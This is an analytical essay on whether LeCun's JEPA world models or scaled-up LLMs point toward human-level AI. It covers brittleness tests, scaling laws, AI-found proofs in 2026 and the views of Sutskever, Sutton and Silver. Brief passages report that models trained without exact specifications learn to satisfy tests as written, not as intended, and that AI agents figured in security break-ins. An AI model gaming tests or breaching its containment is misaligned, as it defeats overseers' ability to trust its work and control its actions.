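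The result with one week of video is probably the best evidence for LeCun here, because a week is well within a baby's experience. It bears on his 2015 claim that babies learn basic notions about objects instead of being born with them, since a network with no built-in idea of an object picked up something similar. It doesn't show that babies learn the same way. The 62% also suggests that watching may not be enough. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, argues the same.

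Maes and colleagues ran the surprise test on a much smaller system, LeWorldModel, in three simulated worlds. It has only 15 million weights, trains on one graphics chip in a few hours, and plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, a rival that relies on a large frozen encoder. LeWorldModel's prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but a sudden change in an object's colour had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. This might suggest that the model had learned to be more sensitive to physics than to appearances.

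### What happens when somebody repaints the background

A second paper from much of the same team undermines that conclusion. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, May 2026) compared several world models in simulation under matched conditions. In the Push-T task, where the model must push a block into a target position, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time in situations like those it had trained on. DINO-WM succeeded 92% of the time, and PLDM, an older JEPA with a far more complicated loss, 78%.

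In a further test, LeWorldModel's success rate fell sharply when things looked different. It was 50.8% with nothing altered, 6% with a recoloured background, and 12% with either a recoloured pusher or a differently shaped block. PLDM did about as badly in most of these conditions, though changing the pusher's shape did not lower its success rate. DINO-WM's rate fell less, but it started at 20%. A child who has learned to push a block across a table does not have to learn again when somebody repaints the table, so these models lack much of what LeCun set out to explain.

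Two other results in the same paper are harder to attribute to small networks. Successful and failed plans had largely overlapping prediction errors, so better prediction, which JEPA training aims for, did not reliably lead to better action. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, a program that copied an expert's actions, with no world model, scored 84%, compared with 72% for LeWorldModel and 86% for DINO-WM. Maes, LeCun and their colleagues conclude that more robust models may need both better architectures and "systematic scaling".

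Within days of the brittleness results, David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero posted *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it contains a formal proof in the architecture's favour, but adds that the guarantees depend heavily on how the model is trained. In October, *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) identified a "velocity blind spot" in JEPA world models. V-JEPA 2's robot model and LeWorldModel both encode each frame separately, and a still frame does not show how fast anything is moving. *LeWAM* (2026), from the same month, combined a JEPA with a method for generating actions and tested the combination on physical robots. One member of its team built the hardware, collected all the robot data and trained the models for it, which is the kind of human work LeCun would like machines to take over.

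### The A-B-M design

An animal would keep learning if the background were repainted, and Dupoux and colleagues propose a machine, called A-B-M, that would do the same. They divide learning between two systems. System A learns by observation. Between six and nine months, for example, babies become specialists in human faces and lose the ability to tell monkey faces apart. JEPA and an LLM's training on text both fall under System A. System B learns by action, as a child does by rolling and crawling before walking.

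Each system could make up for the other's weaknesses. System A can't choose its own data, and because it learns only by observing, it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B can discover causes by trying things, but it needs a huge number of attempts and a clear reward. System A would give System B compact summaries, a world model to plan with and a reward for curiosity. In return, System B would collect informative data for System A, at first just by moving its eyes.

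System M, the controller, decides which of them learns, from what, and when. Besides prediction error and uncertainty, it would respond to signals from the body, such as pain or low energy, and to built-in detectors for things like faces and heights. A learner might need such a controller to imitate somebody, for example, because it has to watch the other person, work out how their movements correspond to its own differently shaped body, try them, and go back to watching when they fail. Roboticists mostly avoid this problem by steering the robot's arm themselves while it records the movements.

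System M would not learn during the machine's lifetime; its rules would be fixed from the start, like an instinct. Dupoux and colleagues admit that this "may seem a bit extreme", since people learn new ways of learning at school, but argue that a fixed controller could handle this by sending a teacher's words to the other two systems.

There is a difficulty in getting started. System A needs the data that System B collects, System B needs System A's summaries, and System M needs sensible signals from both. The evolution-like outer process is meant to find a workable starting point. Written out, it wraps one loop around another:

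inner loop (one life): A and B after each step = Update(M, A, B, environment)

outer loop (many lives): choose φ to minimise L(everything A and B became during the life)

Here φ corresponds to the genes. It determines the initial state of A and B, and all of M. People write the score L by hand, so that it is low for a successful life, and build the environments. The two loops do everything else.

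The approach needs an enormous amount of computation because the outer loop learns only from finished lives, so each of the millions of simulated lives it needs is a single data point. A million lives of only two simulated years each would total two million years. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than reality, would need two years to simulate them, and the learning inside each life would have to run just as fast. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied, and they say the approach could first prove useful for machines with narrower jobs.

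The full design is hard to judge because it exists only as a diagram and some equations, but separate pieces of it work. Some reinforcement-learning programs replay the experiences whose outcomes differed most from their predictions, which is a small part of what System M would do. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes another piece, a model LeCun helped develop that adapts while planning when the world doesn't match what it learned, for example because an object is lighter than expected. But nobody has yet combined the pieces, so there is no evidence that the combination would learn as a child does, or that the outer loop would find a good System M with a practical amount of computation.

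### Rivals, predecessors and the comparison with LLMs

LeCun has said that a generative model that tries to predict every detail of the future "will fail", but companies have kept building generative world models. World Labs' *Atlas*, released in September 2026, produces up to a minute of video that stays consistent in three dimensions as the camera moves, and World Labs says that it keeps improving with more computing power. Ten years earlier, LeCun had hoped that predicting video would teach a network that the world has three dimensions, and Atlas behaves as if it had learned this. His supporters can point out that Atlas trained partly on 3D data, so it did not have to learn this from video alone.

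They can also answer that a model may draw a scene convincingly and still be a poor guide to action. Assran and colleagues tested this with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Choosing a single robot action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, which considered ten times as many possibilities. The robot picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 50% when using V-JEPA 2, but never succeeded with either object when using Cosmos. This was a small test in one laboratory by JEPA's own developers, who believed they were the first to control a robot with Cosmos, and it is weak evidence about newer generators. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* cites a separate study which found that training to predict does more than training to reconstruct the image to make a video model's summaries useful for choosing actions. That supports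 LeCun's design, but it concerns what the summaries contain and not how well a robot performs. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), different research communities still use different benchmarks, and real validation will require putting the models to work in the physical world. Until then, which approach works better remains an open question.

Another complaint is that the ideas are old. Maes and colleagues, in the brittleness paper, trace the use of predictive models to guide decisions back to control engineers of the 1960s and 1970s. *Predictive Closure* (2026), a recent analysis of JEPA, cites a 1990 report by Jürgen Schmidhuber with both "self-supervised" and "planning" in its title. LeCun himself said at a computer-vision conference in September that JEPA did not come out of thin air, according to *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, published by the Chinese technology site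 雷峰网. This history matters mainly for what it implies about the missing principles. If researchers had the outline by 1990, then part of what they lacked was the computing power and engineering to make it work, which is closer to his opponents' view. LeCun has a better case that an idea was missing when it comes to the remedies for collapse, which are newer.

JEPAs compare less well with LLMs. No JEPA writes programs or proves theorems, and Assran and colleagues had to connect V-JEPA 2 to an LLM to answer questions about videos. LeCun would reply that he is after a different and more basic kind of understanding, and that JEPAs are still tiny. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports on a study posted on 29 October in which LeCun and Balestriero say that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times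 its size. A better picture ought to lead to better performance on tasks people want done, but so far JEPA's clearest successes are with cups, boxes and simulated blocks.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, but according to Tech Times it had only about a dozen staff and no product in June. AMI Labs says on its website that it is developing world models that ignore unpredictable details and predict abstract representations, for use in industry, robotics, healthcare and other fields, but it gives no results there. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that at a conference in September, Michael Rabbat, who leads the company's work on world models and helped develop V-JEPA 2, described AMI Labs as being in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products.

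## The case that known methods are enough

Many of the people building the largest AI systems think they already have the ideas they need. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that deep learning "got predictably better with scale", and in January 2025 that his company was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still believed the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" he had written in 2017. According to that hypothesis, clever techniques matter much less than the amount of computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, and whether the objective can keep driving improvement at any scale.

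Someone who thinks known methods are enough can accept LeCun's first two premises, that animals learn in ways machines do not and that nobody knows how. Such a person disputes the third, that human-level AI needs those unknown principles. The view still leaves room for many new inventions, as long as they are the kind engineers have already been making while scaling up their systems.

### Why a mysterious brain is weak evidence

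In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo uses the comparison with flight to argue against the conclusion LeCun draws from it. Kokotajlo, who then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, imagines two people arguing in the late 1800s. Shorty says that an engine's power for its weight is what matters, and that people will fly within a few years of building motors as good as a bird's muscles. Longs replies that birds soar for miles without flapping and steer without crashing, that nobody knows how they do it, and that evolution needed billions of generations to get there. Kokotajlo and an assistant collected figures on old engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle, even though Longs was right about the birds. He concludes that the decade of the first flight depended on engines, though insight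 and experiment determined who made it.

His argument does not depend much on the history. If a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human-level AI, brains would still look as intricate as they do now, because evolution could not have made them that large. A brain ten times as big would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times as long would expose an animal to predators for longer. Evolution could refine the design over millions of generations without these drawbacks. Brains also needed instincts that make animals reproduce, which add complexity without adding intelligence.

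Bayes' rule shows how little follows from the mystery:

new odds = old odds × P(mysterious brain, if known methods are enough) / P(mysterious brain, if they are not)

If the first probability is 0.95 and the second is 1, someone who initially gave a 50% chance that known methods are enough should lower it to about 49%.

Kokotajlo says that to make the objection sound, a critic has to name a property of brains and argue both that AI needs it and that engineers will not find it soon after they have enough computing power. He sketches such an argument about data efficiency. Important jobs such as running a company or designing chips offer little data to learn from, larger networks need less data but perhaps still too much, and decades of trying have not closed the gap with brains. He calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it, because he suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued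 just as well about energy efficiency, which aeroplanes turned out not to need, or about control in the air, which turned out not to be very hard.

LeCun's argument meets half of this standard. He names properties that he says AI needs, but mostly without showing why it needs them. He also says that nobody can tell how many concepts are missing, which makes it hard for him to argue that finding them will take long.

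### What the Wright brothers needed

The history of flight supports Kokotajlo's argument less than his graph suggests. In 1903 Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had a 52-horsepower engine that weighed about 200 pounds with its cooling water. The Wright brothers had a 12-horsepower engine that weighed about 180 pounds. Langley's engine had nearly four times as much power for its weight, but his machine fell into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. In 1902 the brothers had made many hundreds of glides without an engine to learn how to control a wing. Control looks easy in hindsight partly because they had worked on it for years.

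They also needed data. Engineers of the time estimated lift with the formula

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

where k is a constant for air and C depends on the wing's shape and its angle. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. They built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, tested some 200 model wings in it, and found that k was about 0.0033 rather than the accepted 0.005. That error alone would have cut the lift to about two thirds of the forecast. The remaining factor of two, which brought it down to a third, came from using values of C measured on a differently shaped wing. They then designed their propellers from the same measurements, treating each blade as a wing that moves in a circle.

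LeCun's use of the comparison with flight also has a weakness. The theory that explains lift from the shape of a wing, developed by Martin Kutta, Nikolai Joukowsky and Ludwig Prandtl, came mostly after the first aeroplane flew in 1903. The "aerodynamics" behind that aeroplane was largely a table of numbers. Flight took both power and know-how, but the know-how came from a few years of cheap experiments rather than a general theory. That is closer to Kokotajlo's picture, but flight is only one case. He calls it weak evidence and would like somebody to study other inventions that had a model in nature.

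It is also unclear what in AI corresponds to the power of an engine. Kokotajlo suggests a network as big as a brain that trains for a human lifetime, but leaves the details vague. By LeCun's basic estimate, a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which comes to 10^25 over 30 years (about 10^9 seconds). The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that to train GPT-4, released in 2023. But the largest models are still smaller than a brain, with trillions of weights compared to the 10^15 synapses that LeCun's figures imply. If the amount of computation is what matters, the "few years" that Shorty asked for have already begun.

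### The scaling formula

The belief that bigger is better rests on measurements. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss when the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

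DeepMind's largest model in that study had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. Its loss under the formula is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would take about a hundred times as much computation and reduce the loss to about 1.81, halving the avoidable part. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and got rather different constants but the same kind of curve.

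Before paying for an expensive training run, a company can use such a curve to estimate the result, and this predictability is much of what Altman and Amodei are talking about. But the curve predicts only loss, not which abilities a model with a loss of 1.81 will have that a model at 1.94 lacked. It also shows that computing power alone can lower the loss only so far. If developers have only 30 trillion pieces of text, the third term stays near 0.07 however large the network is, so the loss cannot fall below about 1.76. In this respect the best-known scaling formula supports LeCun, who has always said that the gains from scaling on text must run out.

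Since 2022 developers have found two further ways to use computing power. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and reported that its score on a mathematics competition rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per answer. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method. It took a model that had learned to predict text, gave it problems with known answers, and rewarded correct final answers in a fixed format, without supplying examples of human reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training it also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps.

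Reinforcement learning also follows a predictable curve, but this one is S-shaped. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that performance rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens out under a ceiling. They could predict the later part of a large run from the early part. Different training recipes had different ceilings. With a poor recipe, more computing power only brings the model closer to a low ceiling, and raising that ceiling takes a better idea.

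Whether this counts against LeCun depends on what one considers a new idea. Training on checkable answers uses backpropagation and reinforcement learning, both decades old, so its supporters can fairly call it a known method that researchers finally got to work. LeCun could call it one of the "few conceptual breakthroughs" he expects. The two sides might agree on everything that happens in the next ten years and still disagree about who was right. The dispute is about more than definitions when LeCun says what such systems will be unable to do.

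### Hinton on backpropagation and the brain

In Kokotajlo's post, Longs's modern counterpart objects that artificial networks learn by backpropagation while brains probably do something else. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, came to think the difference may favour the machines. He had looked for decades for a way a brain could do something like backpropagation, and in December 2022 he proposed a different rule that would be easier for nerve cells to carry out. A few months later he told Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* that people have 100 trillion connections in their brains and large language models have a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. "So maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us," he said.

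A second advantage, according to Hinton, is that developers can run thousands of identical copies of a network, give each one different data, and add up the changes that backpropagation calculates for their weights. The result is the same as if a single network had seen all the data. A person can share what they have learned only by describing it, which is slow, and others then have to learn it again from the description.

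The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the learning rule, however, because GPT-4 also read thousands of times more than any person could. Its knowledge may owe more to that reading than to the rule. Hinton himself has long pointed out that people have very many connections and little experience, while LLMs have the reverse. Backpropagation may be superb at fitting a lot of knowledge into a small network, and the brain's rule may be better at learning a lot from little experience, which is the ability LeCun is asking about. He already uses backpropagation, so he could agree with everything Hinton says about the learning rule and still say that the objective and the organisation of learning are missing.

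### Learning a task without changing a weight

In the same interview, Hinton disputed the claim that only people can learn quickly. He said the argument fails once you give a large language model something new to do, because it picks up new tasks extremely fast. He was referring to in-context learning, which OpenAI made famous in 2020 with GPT-3. A user types a few examples of a task, such as sentences with their translations, and the model applies the pattern to a new case without any change to its weights.

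A small example shows how this can happen even if learning means changing weights. Suppose the examples are pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the question is what goes with 3. One way to answer is to train a tiny model, y = w × x, by gradient descent. If w starts at 0 and the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the slope of the loss is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. A step of size 0.2 then raises w to 2, so the answer is 2 × 3 = 6.

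Another way never writes down w at all. It multiplies each example's y by the product of that example's x and the new x, adds the results and scales the sum:

0.2 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

This is the same calculation in a different order. A simplified version of the attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can also do this calculation on its input text. It compares the new item with each earlier one and adds up what followed the earlier items, weighted by how closely each matches the new one. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers trained on problems of this kind learned to behave as if they were running gradient descent internally. It is much less certain whether LLMs do this when they process language.

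The ability goes well beyond number puzzles. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar, a word list and some sample sentences of Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model translated into it about as well as a person who had studied the same material. This counts against LeCun's complaint about huge numbers of trials, since the model picked up a new task from a book. Still, Gemini has to be given the grammar again in the next session, whereas the person remembers some Kalamang. And the ability to learn in context came from training on a vast amount of text.

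### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Supporters of known methods now point mainly to results, above all to three in mathematics and computer science.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The problem, which had been open for about 90 years, is whether the smooth flow of a fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that the equations can produce a singularity, a point where speeds become infinite, in finite time. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had settled two Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones, and about 88 hours later its agents had solved this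 one. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) gives the number of agents as 10,000 and describes the effort as costly. If all of them ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years.

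The rumours came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had worked together on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. By Buckmaster's account, which Willison summarises, they had a breakthrough on 15 August, and OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of their work had reached it. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool, and says he got no answer to that question. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If the agents did get a hint about the right approach, their 88 hours of work are weaker evidence of what they could find unaided. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced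 a stronger solution on 20 November, according to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

The second result, from 26 October, concerns a puzzle that *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) describes using a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all settings of n switches takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which any method needs a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to n. An OpenAI model refuted this with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

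The algorithm won't help anyone solve real puzzles. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that even the better version tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. But many theorems that a problem is hard relied on the hypothesis, and they have now lost that support. 许 reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the checking and release of the result, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the group rewrote it before publication.

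Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below x differs from a known smooth estimate by at most roughly √x × log x. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that the zeros lie no more than 3/8 from the line. At dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether AI would need several more years to prove the full hypothesis, and he answered that one could no longer be sure of such things.

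The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Dozens of people compiled it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it is correct. The communities compared its final theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted earlier, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. Two of those programs have themselves been proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

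Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he saw that two ideas, one of them quite new, might combine, and steered the work to the right setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". Claude proposed the step he thought would astonish other mathematicians, which was to chain together about √X copies of a construction called a theta lift for a sum of length X.

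In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) replies that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. He may well be right about this proof, but the same claim is harder to make about AI mathematics in general. In October OpenAI released 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

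A more serious reservation is that people have learned little so far. James Maynard of Oxford told WNYC that it was very difficult to extract any understanding from the 166 pages on Navier–Stokes (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The Riemann proof would fill 60,000 pages, though Alpöge says most of it is probably unnecessary (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Being unreadable makes a proof less useful, but it is still a proof, and finding it required picking out an argument that works from an enormous number of possible ones.

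Neither company has published a full account of how it trained these models. The methods they have disclosed seem familiar: language models, a lot of computing power, many agents working in parallel, and software that checks the output. None of these resembles JEPA or the A-B-M design. The companies may still be withholding a training idea that LeCun would consider a new principle.

### Can LLMs search and plan?

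LeCun's specific claims are weaker than his general one. The Decoder reports that in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist who works on AI at Google, he argued that LLMs cannot truly plan and therefore pose no existential threat. The claim about planning is now false as a statement about all subjects, because finding a proof that had been missing for 90 years requires setting intermediate goals, pursuing some of them at length and abandoning the ones that fail. LeCun has acknowledged that newer systems do a kind of search he calls primitive, which may be accurate, but it has gone much further than he expected.

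His better reply is that mathematics already supplies what his world model is supposed to supply, which is knowledge of what each action leads to. A planner needs that knowledge. In Lean, a computer works out the result of each step perfectly and at once, and mistakes do no harm. Nobody has such a checker for actions in a kitchen. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, makes a similar point about office work. A theorem is already an exact specification, which mathematicians have gone over for decades, but most jobs have nothing like it, and writing one can cost more than doing the job. Kruer notes that chip projects reportedly employ about three engineers on specification and checking for every designer. Without an exact specification, Kruer argues, models learn to satisfy the test as written rather than its intent.

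The objection is a good one, but even if it holds, known methods could still cover a lot, because programs, chip designs and much of AI research itself can be tested, if imperfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, wrote after the Riemann proof that its methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. If both men are right, the open questions are how much of human ability can't be tested, and how well skill at testable tasks carries over to the rest.

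LeCun has hardly changed his public position. In an April lecture, he said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). That does not explain the autumn's proofs, since fluent language does not help a proof pass a proof checker. In a recent interview, reported at the end of November, he said that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI, because systems have to understand the real world and that is very hard (杨, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026). Many of his opponents could agree with this. Known methods include self-supervised learning from video and reinforcement learning on robots, and developers stopped relying on text alone some time ago. To answer the case for known methods, he would need to show that they fail on the physical world too, and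 his own company's models have so far had only modest successes there.

The same report compares LeCun's view with that of Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that LLMs lack the creative leaps of human genius and should build physical intuition in simulated worlds before they derive formulas. Alpöge's description of the √X step sounds much like such a leap, and no one has reported that a simulated world was involved.

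LeCun's reasons for not worrying about AI agents have changed, however. When he argued against Brown, he relied on what LLMs could not do. In October he told *Fortune* that the agents behind recent security incidents, including a July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly built enclosures (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He was now blaming the people who built the enclosures, an argument that does not depend on the agents being unable to plan.

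### Brown against LeCun

The debate is probably the clearest direct exchange between the two positions. Pioneer Works, the New York arts centre behind *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, hosted it while LeCun was still at Meta. Brown compared training with evolution, which produced eyes and brains by following a simple rule, to leave more offspring. Minimising the error in predicting the next word is also a simple rule, and he argued that at a large enough scale it too may produce things nobody designed. He pointed out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers who look inside them find pathways for doing arithmetic that no programmer put there. He saw no sign that improvement was levelling off.

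LeCun answered that what works for words fails in the physical world, where nobody can list every possible future, and observed that no robot can yet clear a dinner table. According to the notes in Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, he also said he had seen three generations of researchers wrongly announce that human-level intelligence was near.

Results in the year since have favored Brown, at least in mathematics. But his comparison with evolution has a weakness. Evolution had the whole physical world to work with and took a very long time, and a simple rule may not produce results soon. The failed predictions that LeCun cites from earlier generations are evidence, but weak evidence. None of those generations had a system that could prove open theorems, and the same failures could have come before a correct prediction. LeCun's point about the dinner table is more specific,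 and the theorems proved in the autumn don't refute it.

### Who has money in it

Almost everyone in this argument stands to gain from being right. OpenAI and Anthropic sell LLMs and raise money on the expectation that larger ones will be worth far more. Brown works for Google, which also sells them, and Alpöge works for Anthropic. LeCun's AMI Labs raised its billion dollars on the premise that LLMs are a dead end, and he told *Fortune* that Amodei, who competes with him for researchers and capital, was "deluded". Hinton, by contrast, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he presents the superiority of backpropagation as a reason for alarm.

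Readers have to take less on trust with the mathematics than with the forecasts. 许 reports that Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi took no payment from OpenAI and signed no confidentiality agreement. Anyone with a large enough computer can also compile Alpöge's proof and recheck it.

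## Researchers who agree something is missing but differ on what, or how soon

Several prominent researchers agree with LeCun that people learn in a way nobody can yet reproduce. They disagree with him and with one another about what is missing, and their estimates of when human-level AI will arrive range from a few years to several decades.

### Sutskever: people are simply better at learning

Ilya Sutskever helped start the race to scale up AI models as co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist while it built GPT-3 and GPT-4. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had raised $3 billion by the time Patel interviewed him. In that interview, published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, he said the most fundamental problem with today's models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

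Sutskever uses "generalising" to mean coping with situations that differ from the training examples. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says models resemble the first student because developers train them on every competition problem they can find, plus others they generate. He thinks this may be why a model that excelled on hard tests could still introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

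LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever replies that evolution may deserve much of the credit, since animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks his own eyesight was good enough for driving when he was five. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he reasons, they must have a better general way of learning than current AI does, and their example proves that one is possible.

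The weak step in Sutskever's argument is from "no inborn preparation for algebra" to "better learning in general". Evolution may have prepared people for things that algebra draws on, such as language, spatial reasoning and learning from a teacher. He also admits that nerve cells may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy. The proofs of autumn 2026 don't refute him, though, because he claimed only that people were better at learning mathematics and coding, and had already granted that models were better than the average person at doing them.

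Sutskever has opinions about what the principle is but says circumstances make it hard to discuss them, so nobody outside SSI can judge them. When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person, he answered "5 to 20" years. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik wrote "probably decades" about much the same ability, so the forecasts overlap only at the upper end of Sutskever's range.

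He is optimistic partly because testing an idea may not take much hardware. He recalls that AlexNet, the image recogniser he helped build in 2012, trained on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. According to The Decoder, he clarified after the interview that progress from scaling won't stall but that "something important" will still be missing.

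### Sutton and Silver: the cherry on LeCun's cake

LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake puts reinforcement learning last, as the cherry. He presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2016, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* points out that LLM developers have since followed the recipe: a great deal of self-supervised learning, then some supervised examples, then reinforcement learning on top. The ranking comes from how much feedback each method gets from one example. A grade of pass or fail carries

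information in bits = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

where p is the chance of passing. A model that passes half the time gets one bit from each attempt, and a model that passes once in a hundred attempts gets 0.08. A label that picks out one of 1,000 categories carries up to 10 bits, and LeCun put a missing stretch of video at millions.

Text falls in between. The DeepMind model described earlier had a loss of 1.94 for each piece of text, or about 2.8 bits, so a document of 10,000 pieces gave it about 28,000 bits. All but about 3,600 of those bits came from word choices that even a perfect predictor could not have guessed. If the model instead writes a solution of 10,000 pieces and receives a single grade, it gets at most one bit. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, described this to Patel in October 2025 as "sucking supervision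 through a straw".

Reinforcement learning can use a large share of the computing power even if it supplies a small share of the information. Sutskever had read that companies were by then using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for learning to predict text. He explained that long attempts take a lot of computing power and that each yields little learning.

Richard Sutton and David Silver would start from reinforcement learning, the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Silver, his former student, led the DeepMind team behind AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In *Tutorial*, a set of conference slides from the same year, Silver wrote "AI = RL + DL", or reinforcement learning plus deep learning. In his view, reward defines the goal and deep learning finds whatever representation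 of the world the goal requires.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits and that the next generation of systems will learn mostly from what happens when they act. They think human feedback also limits a system if people rate its answers before anyone has tried them. For example, an expert reading a cake recipe can only guess at the taste that someone who has eaten the cake can report. Sutton went further in a September 2025 conversation with Patel, saying that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that without a goal it has no standard for what is right.

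Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error in a proof checker. The proofs of autumn 2026 partly fit this approach, since the models got feedback from a checker on whether their work was correct. But those models had also learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, which Sutton considers a distraction.

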